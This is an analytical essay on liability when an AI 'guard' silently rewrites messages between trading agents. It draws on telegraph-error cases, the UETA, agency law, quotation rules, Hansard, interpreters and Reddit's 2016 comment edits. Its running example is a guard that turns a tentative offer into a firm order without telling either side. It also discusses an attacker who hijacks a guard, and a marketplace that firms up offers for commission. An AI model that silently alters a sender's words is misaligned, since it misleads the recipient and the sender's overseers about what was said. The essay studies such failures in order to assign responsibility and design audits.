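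The company argued that it owed Ayer only the price of the telegram. Its printed form limited its liability unless the sender paid 50% more to have the message "repeated", or telegraphed back for comparison. The court held the limit void, reasoning that a company with public privileges should do its work carefully without an extra fee.

American courts later moved toward the English rule. The Eighth Circuit's *Western Union Telegraph Co. v. Cowin & Co* (1927) reviews both lines of cases. Cowin telegraphed an offer to supply steel for a school in Duluth, Minnesota, for $29,100, but it arrived as $25,100. The contractor used the lower figure in its own bid, won the job, and learned of the error the next afternoon, when Cowin's confirmation arrived by post. Cowin eventually agreed to supply the steel for $25,600, which was $2,009.46 below cost, and sued Western Union for the difference.

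The Eighth Circuit ruled against Cowin. It treated the telegraph company as an independent contractor that the sender had no power to supervise, so the wrong figure did not bind Cowin. Because Cowin could have refused the job, the court considered its loss voluntary. In an 1883 turpentine case, a Georgia court had let a merchant recover from the telegraph company after honouring a misquoted price in good faith. The merchant could recover whether or not the price was binding, since refusing to honour it would have lost him business and credit. The difference matters to a buyer's company that accepts the firm order to keep a good supplier, because under the Eighth Circuit's approach it might recover nothing from the guard's vendor.

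German law lets a person cancel a declaration that was communicated incorrectly, but the person must then compensate the other side for relying on it. Section 120 of the German Civil Code (*Bürgerliches Gesetzbuch*) allows cancellation on the same conditions as for a mistake, mainly that the person would not have made the declaration knowing the facts and assessing them rationally. Section 122 caps the compensation at what the deal was worth to the other side.

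To compare these rules, suppose the supplier has spent $300 preparing the delivery and would have made a profit of $1,000. Assume for now that a guard counts as a telegraph company.

| Rule | Does the buyer's company have a contract for 500 units? | What the supplier can claim |
|---|---|---|
| *Henkel v. Pape* | No | Nothing from the buyer |
| *Ayer* | Yes | $1,300 from the buyer, which can then sue a careless guard operator |
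| *Cowin* | No | Its loss, from a careless guard operator |
| German Civil Code | Yes, until the buyer cancels | $300 from the buyer |

A careless carrier ultimately bears the loss under both *Ayer* and *Cowin*, though by different routes. If the carrier wasn't careless or can't pay, the sender bears the loss under *Ayer* and the recipient bears it under *Cowin*.

### How far a guard resembles the telegraph

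The courts that protected senders did so because senders had no control over the telegraph company and recipients knew they were reading a copy. In 1889 a Tennessee court stressed that anyone who received a telegram knew the company had put the words into another form and might have got them wrong. The Eighth Circuit quotes this passage at length.

Neither fact holds when the buyer's company silently runs its own guard. The company chose the model, wrote the rules and can turn the guard off, and the supplier doesn't know the guard exists. So the case for binding the company is stronger than the case for binding Ayer.

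If an outside vendor runs the guard for the buyer's company, the company has less control but still chose this way of communicating, so Justice Emery's reasoning fits well. But the company's claim against the vendor may be worth very little. Under a clause like Western Union's, which limited liability to the price of the service, the company would recover one cent on a $6,000 order at ZeroDrift's launch price. The Maine court struck down that clause because telegraph companies had special public privileges, which software vendors usually lack.

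A marketplace that rewrites messages between its members is most like the telegraph company in *Cowin*. Neither member controls the guard, and both chose to trade there. It seems fairest to hold neither member to words that only the marketplace chose, and to let either claim any resulting loss from the marketplace.

Telling the recipient about a change can also move the loss to them. The *Ayer* rule protects only a recipient with no reason to suspect an error, and a German recipient who should have known about the mistake gets no compensation. A supplier that ignored a flag reading "a guard altered this message" would therefore have a weak claim. The buyer's company thus has a selfish reason to flag its guard's changes. It would also be tempted to add a line to the bottom of every message saying that a guard may have altered it, which would shift the risk to suppliers without helping them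 find the altered messages. Courts should give such a line much less weight than a flag on the particular message.

### Accident and design

A guard changes messages because someone set it up to do so, unlike the telegraph clerks, who made mistakes. But a single rewrite can contain both deliberate changes and mistakes. The guard removed the $11.50 under the buyer's own rule, so the buyer's company can't call that part an error. If the operator never asked for firmer offers, the loss of "probably" and "if" was an accident. The telegraph cases apply to that accident, but an operator who knows its guard often makes offers firmer can't keep treating each instance as a surprise.

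Different rules apply to someone who changes a message to cheat. The *Ayer* court excluded forged messages from its rule because the supposed sender never used the telegraph. The Maine Legislature's *Telegraph Companies*, in force in 1857, made owners liable for errors in transmission and dealt with fraud in a separate section. An attacker who took over the guard and sent a made-up order would resemble the forger. An attacker who altered a real offer is harder to classify, because the buyer's agent did send something through that channel.

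A marketplace might also make offers firmer on purpose, because it earns a commission on every sale. It could not plausibly claim to be a neutral carrier that made a mistake, and it might have to answer for the new words as its own, as a website might when it edits its users' posts.

### American law on altered electronic messages

Forty-nine American states have enacted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999. One of them is Maine, the state that decided *Ayer*, and the Maine Legislature's *Effect of change or error* sets out the statute that now applies there. Section 10 of the model law covers changes and errors that occur when one party transmits an electronic record to another. The official comment gives an example very close to the case of a faulty guard, in which a buyer orders 100 widgets and the buyer's own computer system changes the order to 1,000.

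The section has three main rules:

1. If the parties agreed on a security procedure that would have detected the change, and only one of them followed it, that party can escape the effect of the changed record.
2. An individual who makes a mistake while dealing with another party's automated system can undo the transaction if the system offered no chance to prevent or correct the mistake. The individual must report the mistake promptly, return what they received and not have benefited from it.
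3. In all other cases, the parties' contract and the ordinary law apply, including the law of mistake.

Suppose the two companies had agreed to check every offer against the sender's signed hash, and the supplier's software skipped the check. Under the first rule, the buyer's company could then avoid the 500-unit order. Without such an agreement, under the third rule, general law governs the dispute, and the telegraph cases are still among the closest precedents.

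According to the official comment, the second rule covers only errors that a human individual makes, so it would probably not cover a change that a company's guard made to its own agent's message. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) treats the rule more broadly, as letting customers reverse a transaction when an AI agent gave them no way to correct an error, even if the provider's terms make customers responsible for the agent's mistakes.

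Other parts of the Act favour the supplier. A record is attributable to a person if it was that person's act, which, according to the comment, includes acts of the person's automated tools. Two machines can form a contract without any human reviewing the terms. Under the comment, the necessary intention comes from how people programmed and used the machines. The buyer's company programmed one machine to send messages in its name and another to alter them, so it would have trouble arguing that it intended neither result.

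### When agents make contracts

Much of the recent legal work on AI agents starts from agency law, the rules for people who act on others' behalf. *Generative Gap Filling* says courts will instinctively turn to it. The first issue is whether the agent had authority. According to *AI Agents and the Law* (2025), this includes implied authority to do what the agent reasonably understands to be necessary for its task. The guard's task was to keep bid prices confidential. Making the offer firm wasn't necessary for that, so the guard probably exceeded its authority by doing so.

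The buyer's company may still be bound to the supplier, because a principal can also be bound by ostensible authority. As *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains, this arises when the principal's words or conduct represent to an outsider that an agent has authority, and the outsider reasonably relies on that. The buyer's company gave its agent an account in the company's name and let it discuss prices. Unless something in the message looked odd, the supplier could reasonably rely on it.

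A human agent who exceeds their authority can become personally liable, but that rule doesn't help the supplier here because a guard can't pay. A better fit is the rule that agents who hide that they work for someone else can be liable on the contracts they make. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) defends this rule on the grounds that the agent is in the best position to tell the other side. The same reasoning supports making the operator of an undisclosed guard pay for losses that a notice would have prevented, since the operator knows the guard exists and can easily tell the supplier.

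Even if everyone agrees that the company is bound, they may disagree about the terms. "Delivery by 1 March" could mean that the buyer may cancel if the goods arrive on 2 March, or only that it can claim compensation for the delay. Courts often interpret an ambiguous phrase by asking what the parties understood when they made the deal. The original said "if you deliver by 1 March", which strongly suggests the first meaning, but the supplier never saw the "if". *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) warns that for contracts written by machines, "no one may ever have been on the other end". The buyer's message had two writers, the agent and the overseer, who meant different things.

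Some lawyers think this matters less than it seems. Hoffman discusses an argument by Dan Gervais and John Nay that contract law enforces what a reasonable person would take the words to mean, whatever anyone privately intended. On that view, the supplier is entitled to the ordinary meaning of "We will take 500 units". Hoffman accepts this only in part, noting that the party who wants to enforce a promise must actually have believed it was serious, and that courts look beyond the wording when it is truly ambiguous.

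Hoffman also drafts a contract clause that would keep agents' logs out of most of these disputes. The final order would be conclusive evidence of the terms, and neither side could use prompts, logs or models' reasoning to reinterpret it. The clause makes exceptions for proving fraud, showing whether the order is the genuine and complete record, and deciding whether an agent acted within its authority. Under it, the buyer couldn't use its log of "can probably" to argue that "will" meant something weaker, but could still use the log to argue that the guard had no authority to make a firm offer.

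These arguments remain largely untested. Hoffman and Bridget McCormack, who heads the American Arbitration Association, expect courts to apply doctrines not designed for autonomous agents, with costly and unpredictable results, according to AAA-ICDR's *When AI Agents Transact, What Happens Next?*. Meanwhile, the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* reports that companies offering shopping agents rely on contract terms, logs of the agents' actions and features that prevent errors.

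Companies can avoid some disputes by checking a deal before it becomes final. Reid and colleagues suggest that both agents state the terms in a fixed format before either commits, and that the companies get a cooling-off period to object. The buyer's agent would report a tentative offer that depends on delivery, the supplier's agent would report a firm order, and the mismatch would stop the deal. This works only if the guard can't rewrite these statements too. A form with separate fields for quantity, price and whether the commitment is firm would help, because ordinary code could check it for forbidden content.

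### The minimum audit record

These arguments all depend on evidence of what the guard did, so an operator needs at least six items for each changed message. The rule number, version and times in this example are invented.

| Item | Entry for the buyer's message |
|---|---|
| Original | "We can probably take 500 units at $12 if you deliver by 1 March; another bidder is at $11.50." |
| Delivered text | "We will take 500 units at $12, delivery by 1 March." |
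| Rule | Rule 14: do not disclose a rival supplier's bid price |
| Guard version | Guard 2.3, with the model and instructions in use since 4 January |
| Time | Received 10 February, 09:14:07; delivered 09:14:08 |
| Who was told | Supplier's agent: no. Buyer's agent: no. Buyer's company: log entry only |

The first three items identify the cause. Comparing the two texts with the rule shows that the buyer's agent was responsible for the disclosure and the guard for the firm offer.

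An investigator who knows the guard's version can run the same message through the same guard many times. The rewrite may differ each time because a language model's output can vary. But if the guard drops "probably" in 60 of 100 attempts, it has a defect that the operator should have found in testing. If the version isn't known, the operator could test a newer guard and truthfully report that it works.

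The time shows whether a correction arrived before the other side acted. Cowin's letter, for example, did not. The last item affects who pays. A supplier that was told has less excuse for relying on the message, and a buyer's company that saw the delivered text and said nothing may have accepted it. Stanford Law School makes a similar point about customers who have a chance to correct an error but don't.

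The supplier may doubt a log the buyer's side keeps. Reid and colleagues recommend a shared log that reveals tampering, with each organisation signing the entries for its own agents. They note that a signature proves only that the organisation committed itself to that account, not that the recorded action happened. The signed hashes described earlier are better evidence of the original text.

The record creates a privacy risk because it preserves what the guard was supposed to keep from spreading. If a guard alters one message in 200, a company that sends a million messages a month will store 5,000 originals each month, and nearly all of them will contain something confidential. An intruder who gets into the guard's log can read these secrets in one place, without the search through a million messages that would normally be needed to find them.

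Even testing a guard can leak confidential information. Strands Agents publishes sample code that tries out a guard without blocking anything, and prints to the console the first 100 characters of any message on which the guard would have intervened. The buyer's message is 93 characters long, so the rival's price would appear in full, possibly to people who have no right to see it.

An operator can reduce the exposure by keeping two copies of the original message. The working log would hold a copy in which ordinary code has masked only the price: "We can probably take 500 units at $12 if you deliver by 1 March; another bidder is at [PRICE]." That is enough to settle the dispute over "probably", and would be enough for most investigators. The operator would encrypt the full original and store it separately, for the rare case in which someone disputes whether the guard was right to intervene.

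How long to keep the full original depends on what the message committed its sender to. The hospital's masked phone numbers don't commit anyone to anything, so its operator could delete those originals within days. The buyer's company would want to keep its record until the deadline for claims over the order has passed, which can take years.

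## How editors, interpreters and parliamentary reporters alter words

Several professions routinely alter people's words and present the result as what those people said. Newspapers shorten readers' letters, parliamentary reporters tidy up speeches, and interpreters replace every word. Each profession has its own rules about what it may change, based largely on what the audience expects.

### Quotations and letters in newspapers

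The Associated Press, an American news agency whose stylebook many newsrooms follow, tells reporters never to alter a quotation, even to correct a small grammatical mistake. According to the Canadian Journalism Foundation's *Cleaning Quotes*, the stylebook lets reporters replace a minor slip of the tongue with an ellipsis, but only with extreme caution. A reporter who has doubts about a quotation should leave it out or ask the speaker to clarify. Similarly, a guard would block the message or send it back to the agent.

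The rule also keeps reporters from favouring some speakers over others. The article's author, a former correspondent in Newfoundland, wondered why a reporter who cleaned up the premier's muddled sentence shouldn't do the same for a fisherman.

Writers usually mark a cut with an ellipsis and an insertion with square brackets. With these marks, two altered versions of the buyer's message would look like this:

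> We can probably take 500 units at $12 if you deliver by 1 March; another bidder is at […].
>
> We [will] take 500 units at $12 …

The first version is fair to both sides. In the second, the supplier can tell from the brackets that someone else added "will", but not that it replaced "can probably". A writer can also mislead while following the convention, as in "We … take 500 units at $12". If an exact quotation won't work, a reporter can paraphrase without quotation marks, so readers know the wording is the reporter's.

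Newspapers commonly print a standing notice that they may edit readers' letters for length and clarity, then publish the edited text under the writer's name without marking the cuts. The writer accepts this by sending the letter. Many papers contact the writer before publication, and some show them the edited version. A writer who dislikes the edits can withdraw the letter or, after publication, ask for a correction. Editing letters is as close as ordinary journalism comes to silent rewriting, but both writers and readers know that papers do it.

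### How far a quotation can change

American libel law is more lenient than the Associated Press. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine, Inc* (1991) concerned a psychoanalyst, Jeffrey Masson, whom the journalist Janet Malcolm had interviewed for a long article. Masson sued over six passages that presented his words as quotations. None of them matched the more than 40 hours of recorded interviews. Here are four of the six:

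| On tape | In the article | Could a jury find a material change? |
|---|---|---|
| Senior analysts saw him as "a private asset but a public liability" | He was "like an intellectual gigolo" | Yes |
| He had attacked psychoanalysis in a lecture because he believed it was "entirely sterile" | The remark was "totally gratuitous. I don't know why I put it in" | Yes |
| He refused to keep quiet about his dismissal, though silence was "the honorable thing to do" and might get him his job back | The same refusal, without the part about getting his job back | Yes |
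| He changed his name because he "just liked" the new one | "it sounded better" | No |

Malcolm said she had taken notes of other, unrecorded conversations. Masson denied this, and the court had to assume for the time being that he was right.

Masson argued that any deliberate change beyond grammar or syntax made a quotation false. The court disagreed because it thought the only workable way to separate tidying from other changes was by what a reasonable reader would understand. It held that an altered quotation counts as a knowing falsehood only if the alteration causes "a material change in the meaning". Meaning includes what the manner of speaking reveals about the speaker, so a change of tone can be enough. Justice Byron White, writing separately, would have counted any knowing misquotation as a knowing falsehood, which is closer to the Associated Press rule.

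The court also rejected the lower court's more permissive test, which protected any quotation that was a "rational interpretation" of what the speaker said. Readers take quotation marks to mean that they are getting the speaker's statement and not the writer's interpretation. A writer who defended a quotation as a reasonable interpretation would therefore fail under *Masson*, but might succeed if readers had been warned, for example by a note that the conversations were reconstructed from memory. An operator would be making the same defence by arguing that a guard's "We will take 500 units" is a reasonable reading of a buyer who seems keen.

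Libel law gives the misquoted person only a limited remedy, because the change must also damage their reputation. A public figure must also prove that the writer knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. Masson won in the Supreme Court but lost at a later trial. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine*, the jury found that some of the quotations were false and one was defamatory, but did not find that Malcolm had been reckless. A firm offer to buy 500 units wouldn't damage the buyer's reputation, so the company would have to rely on contract law.

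### Parliamentary reports

Hansard, the official report of debates in the British Parliament, edits nearly every speech and marks almost none of the changes. Erskine May, the standard guide to parliamentary procedure, allows Hansard's reporters to omit repetitions and correct obvious mistakes, provided the report "leaves out nothing that adds to the meaning of the speech". Members don't approve each edit, but Parliament as a whole has accepted the standard. Hansard also tells readers that its reports are only "substantially verbatim".

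It isn't always clear what counts as repetition. In May 1998 the prime minister, Tony Blair, answered a question about releasing prisoners in Northern Ireland with a single 73-word sentence that included "the answer to his question is yes". Hansard cut part of the sentence, and the MP Peter Robinson complained that the report was inaccurate. In a reply printed in Hansard's *Official Report* (1998), Hansard's editor argued that the "yes" was only part of a longer sentence, and that the edit made the sentence read better without changing its meaning. The Speaker, who chairs the House of Commons, listened to the recording and agreed, although the House doesn't normally let anyone use recordings to challenge Hansard.

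The editor had a reasonable case, because the sentence went on to give Blair's condition that only organisations that had permanently given up violence would qualify. But "yes" can also commit a speaker to the terms of the question. Suppose the supplier asks, "Will you take 500 units at $12, with no returns?" and the buyer's agent replies, "Yes, we'll take 500 units at $12." A guard that cut "yes" as a repetition would also remove the buyer's agreement to "no returns".

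Hansard (1955) records a complaint even closer to the buyer's case. A junior minister had told an MP that something was "not quite true", but the next morning's report read "They are not correct", a complete denial. The minister's secretary had made the change with a reporter's permission, and none of the subeditors noticed.

The House of Lords rules in Hansard (1959) reduced this risk by separating minor corrections from changes that affected the sense of a speech. The editor generally accepted minor corrections without investigation but had to verify the others. If an accepted change was important enough, a later issue included a note about it. A guard could similarly let ordinary code fix a date format immediately but send any change to a price or condition back to the sender.

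Sometimes Hansard reports a speech accurately but the speaker got a fact wrong. The House of Commons Procedure Committee's *Correcting the record* (2023) describes a separate process for these errors. Ministers can't use it to improve an argument that went badly, and Mark Spencer, then Leader of the House, told the committee that nobody should be able to "correct stupidity". Since 2007, a minister's correction has had to state the original error and how the minister is correcting it. The MP who received the wrong information should hear about the correction before Hansard publishes it. The original speech stays in place with a link to the correction.

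The committee found that readers often missed the corrections because the link was a code containing the letters "MC". Corrections that ministers made orally in the chamber had no link. In April 2024, the Speaker extended written corrections to all MPs and announced footnotes in print, links online and a central list (Hansard, 2024).

Correcting a wrong figure can still cause trouble if nobody announces the change. According to The Herald, Scotland's First Minister, Alex Salmond, quietly had the Scottish Parliament's report changed from 18,000 renewable energy jobs to 11,000. This infuriated Liz Smith, an opposition member who had taken part in the original exchange. Replies to a speech can look foolish if the words they responded to have been changed. The Scottish Parliament's *Corrections and changes to the Official Report* now prints the published and corrected texts together, even for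 a change as small as "a jury" to "a juror".

Hansard's editing most resembles a guard's when it protects a secret. *Unfit for Hansard?* (Feldman, 2025) describes an August 1916 speech in which Sir William Gelder complained that the authorities had removed anti-aircraft guns from a town. Newspapers reported that he had named the town, and that another MP had objected that the name could help the enemy. Hansard has only "a certain city on the East Coast" and omits the objection. Feldman concludes that someone probably removed the name. The vaguer phrase kept the secret and left Gelder's complaint intact, much as "we also have another offer" does for the buyer. But Hansard's readers can't tell that he said anything more specific.

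Some legislatures also vary how much reporters may edit, depending on the speaker and the subject. The Parliament of Australia's *Hansard Mission Statement* calls for a stricter record of politically sensitive debates, and says that committee witnesses' exact words should mostly be kept, however confusing. An operator could similarly let an overseer reword an agent's progress reports but not its offers.

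### What interpreters may change

Interpreters have to change the words, so their codes require them to preserve the meaning and tone. The National Council on Interpreting in Health Care, an American professional body, published its *National Standards of Practice for Interpreters in Health Care* in 2005. The standards require interpreters to convey everything "without adding, omitting, or substituting", including remarks that are rude or seem irrelevant, and to keep the speaker's style and tone. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Code of Ethics* has much the same rule for court interpreters, and also requires them to correct any error they discover during the proceeding. According to the U.S. Courts' glossary, conference interpreters have more freedom and often adjust a speech.

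Under the health-care standards, a guard could not soften an angry message or mask the $11.50. An interpreter who heard the rival's price would have to repeat it. The standards instead protect confidences by having the interpreter warn everyone at the start that everything said will be interpreted, so that speakers know not to mention secrets.

Interpreters who want to add something do so openly. The standards suggest beginning with "I, the interpreter", so that nobody mistakes the remark for the doctor's or the patient's. If a doctor uses a difficult term, interpreters may ask the doctor to rephrase it but normally don't simplify it themselves. If the doctor overlooks a life-threatening allergy, they may speak up. NCIHC's *Prompts and Examples*, part of a draft revision, suggests that interpreters correct their own mistakes in a similar way, by admitting the mistake and then giving a better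 version. A guard could also send a correction as its own message: "The guard made a mistake. The buyer's agent wrote 'can probably', not 'will'."

### How often interpreters make errors

Interpreters often fall short of these codes. In a 2003 study in *Pediatrics*, Glenn Flores and colleagues recorded and transcribed 13 visits to a hospital's children's clinic, all involving a Spanish interpreter, and counted the errors. Hospital interpreters handled six of the visits. The rest relied on whoever was available, including nurses, social workers and, in one case, the patient's 11-year-old sibling.

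Flores and colleagues found 396 errors, or about 31 per visit. Just over half were omissions. Another 16% were "false fluency", in which the interpreter used a wrong or nonexistent word. Substitutions accounted for 13%, personal opinions for 10% and additions for 8%. The researchers judged that 63% of the errors could have affected the patient's care, including 53% of those made by hospital interpreters and 77% of those made by the others. One interpreter told a mother to put amoxicillin, an antibiotic that patients swallow, in her child's ears.

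Thirteen visits is a small sample. Flores and colleagues published a larger study in 2012, which *Professional Interpreter Services and the Impact on Hospital Care Outcomes* summarises. It covered 57 emergency visits in Massachusetts, 20 with professional interpreters, 27 with untrained ones and 10 with none. KFF Health News' *Trained Interpreters For Patients With Limited English Can Help Avoid Medical Mishaps* reports that the researchers recorded 1,884 errors, of which 18% could have had clinical consequences. That share depended heavily on training:

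| Interpreter | Errors with potential clinical consequences |
|---|---|
| Professional, at least 100 hours of training | 2% |
| Professional, less training | 12% |
| Untrained | 22% |
| None | 20% |

These are shares of each group's errors, so they don't show which group made the most errors. The families also weren't assigned to interpreters at random. Still, the errors of untrained interpreters were about as likely to be dangerous as those made with no interpreter. An intermediary helps only if it is good at the job, as the experiments with guards on hard mathematics also suggested.

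An interpreter's error can be hard to notice even when everyone is in the room. *I Know Hyena. Do you Know Hyena?*, a paper about dementia assessments, describes an exchange in which a clinician asked in Swedish, "Have you lost interest in your looks?" The interpreter turned this into a statement in Arabic, "You no longer care about your looks." The patient said no, and the interpreter passed that on. The clinician heard a normal answer to the question, but the patient had been contradicting a claim.

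Feinberg, Lee-Laminack and colleagues (2026), in *Google Translate Voice App vs. Qualified Interpreters*, had the app and trained interpreters translate 14 recorded passages of doctors' speech into six languages. Professional translators who hadn't seen the originals translated the results back into English. A clinician then reviewed the passages with errors, without knowing whether the app or an interpreter had produced them. The app made clinically significant errors in 33.3% of its translations, and the interpreters in 4.8%. One error changed "sciatica" to "cyst". The app's error rate was 14.3% in Spanish and Vietnamese, and 42.9% in the four less common languages.

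The comparison wasn't perfectly even, because a researcher read the passages aloud to the app while the interpreters heard the original recordings. Some errors may also have come from the translation back into English. But the interpreters couldn't ask the doctors to clarify anything, which their standards would encourage in a real visit. The app is a translation product, so its error rate is weak evidence of how well a leading language model would rewrite a message in the same language.

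### Monty Python and the right of integrity

In October 1975 the American network ABC showed three episodes of *Monty Python's Flying Circus*, a British comedy series, as a 90-minute special. It cut 24 of the original 90 minutes, partly to make room for advertisements and partly to remove material it considered offensive, but kept the Monty Python name on the programme. In one sketch, a father's conversation turns to sexual words and his wife pours a bucket of water over him. ABC cut that part, so viewers saw him dry and then suddenly soaking wet.

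Monty Python had agreed that the BBC could make only minor changes to its scripts without consulting the group. The BBC licensed the series to a distributor, which allowed ABC to edit it. In *Gilliam v. American Broadcasting Companies* (1976), a federal appeals court ordered a preliminary injunction against further broadcasts of the edited episodes. It held that the BBC couldn't pass on a right to edit that the group had never given it. A similar problem could arise with guards that rewrite agents' messages. A company may let a marketplace mask prices in its buying agent's messages without agreeing that the marketplace's software vendor can rewrite the agent's offers.

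The court also thought that ABC had probably misrepresented the group's work by showing a distorted version under its name. The majority doubted that a brief notice could undo the impression a broadcast makes, since viewers couldn't compare it with the original and might tune in after the notice. Judge Murray Gurfein thought a clear label would be enough for this part of the claim, which rested on trademark law. The Supreme Court later made such claims harder to bring, in *Dastar v. Twentieth Century Fox* (2003).

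Many other countries protect authors more directly. Article 6bis of the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, gives authors the right to object to a distortion or other change to their work that would harm their honour or reputation. Authors keep this right, called the right of integrity, even after they sell the copyright. The United States joined the convention in 1989, but its copyright statute grants an explicit right of integrity only for certain works of visual art.

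In the United States, the Family Movie Act of 2005 lets people use software at home to skip or mute limited parts of a film, such as violent scenes. They must start from an authorised copy, and the software can't make a permanent copy of the altered version. It also can't replace what it removes with new sound or pictures, so the Act permits the equivalent of masking and deletion but not rewriting.

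The Act protects the software's maker from trademark claims only if each showing begins with a clear notice that the film differs from what the director or copyright holder intended. Congress attached this condition even though viewers had chosen the software themselves and so knew it would alter the film. A supplier that doesn't know about the buyer's guard needs notice much more than those viewers did.

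### How well the comparison fits a guard

The table compares the rules for the main professions with a guard that tells neither the sender nor the recipient.

| Who changes the words | Who agrees to this | How the audience can tell | What the speaker can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporter quoting someone | Usually nobody, so the rules are strict | Ellipses and brackets | Ask for a correction, or sue if the change is damaging |
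| Editor of readers' letters | The writer, by sending the letter | A standing notice | Withdraw the letter or complain |
| Hansard reporter | Parliament as a whole | A published standard, and links to corrected facts | Appeal to the editor or the Speaker |
| Health-care interpreter | The patient and clinician | The interpreter announces any remark of their own | Question the interpreter immediately |
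| Silent guard | The operator | It can't | Nothing, until someone reads the log |

The buyer's company can decide how its own software communicates, so the agent's lack of consent matters less than it may seem to. The more serious problem is that nobody who knows what the message meant sees the new version before it goes out. Human editors sometimes skip this check because an author might take hours to reply. The buyer's agent could check a rewrite in seconds, so an operator has less excuse to skip it than a newspaper on deadline.

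Interpreters are the closest match to the guard in speed, since people act immediately on what an interpreter says. A doctor who gets a strange answer can repeat the question, and the supplier's agent could also ask, "Is that a firm order?" But the agent would ask only if the offer looked odd, and the same guard might rewrite the reply. The interpreting studies suggest that a chance to ask questions isn't enough, because many errors sound like normal conversation.

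Interpreters and Hansard reporters also change words to make them easier to understand, which a guard usually doesn't need to do. Without an interpreter, the patient wouldn't understand the doctor, and many speeches would be hard to read without Hansard's editing. The supplier's agent can already read the buyer's original message, so the guard doesn't need an interpreter's freedom to reword all of it. The edit to Gelder's speech is a better model, since it seems to have replaced the name of one town and kept the complaint.

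The last difference is that an agent may have no reputation to protect. Libel law and the right of integrity exist mainly to benefit the speaker or author, and it is hard to see how a guard could insult a program. To that extent, *Masson* and *Gilliam* are weak support for an objection to rewriting. But the buyer's company does have a reputation, which would suffer if the company had to withdraw an offer its guard had written. The rules on quotation also serve the audience. As the U.S. Supreme Court noted in *Masson*, quotations let readers form their own conclusions instead of relying on the writer's. The supplier has the same interest in the buyer's actual words, whether a person or a program chose them.

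If the guard can't deliver those words, it can paraphrase them in its own name, as a reporter does with an unusable quotation. The supplier would receive a message from the guard: "The buyer's agent can probably take 500 units at $12 if you deliver by 1 March. I have left out one confidential detail." The guard could still get something wrong, but the supplier would know the wording was the guard's and could ask the buyer to confirm the offer.

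## Why content moderators mostly remove or label rather than rewrite

Online platforms such as Facebook, YouTube and Reddit check far more messages than any newspaper editor or interpreter, and they could edit any of those messages. But their moderators nearly always leave a user's words unchanged and control who can see them.

### The usual measures

A moderator can restrict a post or suspend the account. The European Commission's *API and Schema* lists the measures that platforms can report when they restrict a post in the European Union: removing it, disabling access to it, demoting it (showing it lower or less often), limiting it by age, restricting replies and other interaction, or labelling it, for example with a warning. The list has no option for changed wording, although a platform could describe such a change under "other".

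The European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* shows about 3.8 billion of these reports over 180 days. Platforms most often disabled access or removed content, but "other" was the third most common measure, so the totals don't rule out rewriting. Still, the form suggests that its designers didn't consider rewriting a normal measure.

Human moderators probably avoid rewriting partly because it takes more work. They can remove a post with one click, but to rewrite it, they have to work out what the user meant and compose new text. A platform also loses very little when a post is removed, because other posts fill the space. Neither reason applies well to a guard, because it can rewrite quickly and a blocked message can hold up other agents. Moderators' habits are therefore weak evidence that rewriting is wrong in itself.

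Some sites allow rewriting but make it visible. On Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, users can edit other people's posts. The page shows who made the latest edit and links to every earlier version, and the author can reverse the edit. Even British wartime censors, who blacked out or cut passages from private letters, resealed the envelopes with labels showing that an examiner had opened them.

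### The Reddit edits of 2016

The best-known case of silent rewriting by a platform happened at Reddit, a site that hosts discussion forums. In November 2016, Reddit banned a forum about Pizzagate, a false conspiracy theory that accused Hillary Clinton's associates of child abuse. Members of r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, responded by insulting Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, whose username is "spez". Some called him a paedophile, according to Fortune (2016).

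Huffman used his administrator access to replace "spez" in these comments with the usernames of r/The_Donald's moderators, so Trump supporters appeared to be insulting the volunteers who ran their own forum. The Next Web's *Reddit CEO secretly tampered with comments from Donald Trump supporters* (2016) reports that members noticed and repeatedly accused Huffman of tampering before he admitted it.

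Huffman defended the edits by saying he had only redirected the abuse and had not changed the posts' meaning (reported by the BBC and repeated in Firstpost's *Reddit CEO Steve Huffman admits to editing posts by Donald Trump fans* (2016)). This is hard to accept, because the target of an insult is part of its meaning. "Spez is a liar" and "The moderator is a liar" accuse different people. A guard that swapped the buyer and the rival bidder in a message would make the same kind of error, even if it changed nothing else.

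Reddit normally puts an asterisk beside the time of an edited comment, but Huffman's edits left none. *Reddit's CEO Edited User Comments* (2016) quotes the journalist Amelia Tait, who considered this crucial because a Reddit user had gone to court over his comments two months earlier. If administrators can change comments without a trace, users can plausibly deny comments they did write, so a few silent edits can make every other comment weaker evidence.

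Huffman, who kept his job, said his colleagues were angry and promised not to do it again. A week later he apologised for compromising users' trust. According to IBTimes UK's *Reddit vows to tackle platform's 'most toxic users'*, he also accepted that it was fair to ask whether the edits had eroded trust in Reddit, and the company announced action against the users it considered most abusive.

Huffman was a chief executive retaliating against personal insults, which isn't much like a guard applying a written policy, and some of the anger was surely about his motive. But his edits would have damaged the comments' value as evidence just as much if he had been correcting spelling.

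### How much editing American law protects

American law gives platforms some freedom to edit. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars courts from treating a website as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. Congress passed it partly to overturn a 1995 New York decision that the online service Prodigy could be liable for a user's libel because it screened its bulletin boards for offensive content. That decision gave companies a reason not to moderate at all, because a service that checked nothing would have been safer.

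The protection covers only content from someone else. A website loses it for any content it helped create or develop, so courts have had to decide how much editing counts as development.

The Ninth Circuit's *Batzel v. Smith* (2003) arose from an email that a handyman, Robert Smith, sent to a website about stolen art. Smith wrote that Ellen Batzel, a lawyer whose house he had worked on, had boasted of being descended from a Nazi leader, and that he believed her paintings were looted. Ton Cremers, who ran the site in his spare time, made minor changes to the wording and sent the message to his mailing list. Batzel denied the story and sued, saying she had lost several clients because of it.

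The court held that Cremers's selection and light editing of the message did not count as developing it. In its view, a publisher's ordinary work includes editing material "while retaining its basic form and message". But the court did not decide whether Cremers was protected, because Smith said he had never expected anyone to publish his email. It sent the case back to determine whether a reasonable person in Cremers's position would have thought the email was for publication.

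In *Fair Housing Coun., San Fernando v. Roommates.Com* (2008), the Ninth Circuit explained where the protection ends. A website for people seeking shared housing required users to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children. The court held that Section 230 did not protect those questions from a claim of housing discrimination.

The court gave the example of a user's message saying that a named person "did not steal the artwork". A website operator who deletes "not" turns an innocent message into a libel and loses protection for it. An operator who corrects spelling, removes obscenities or shortens a message keeps the protection, as long as the edit is unrelated to what makes the message illegal.

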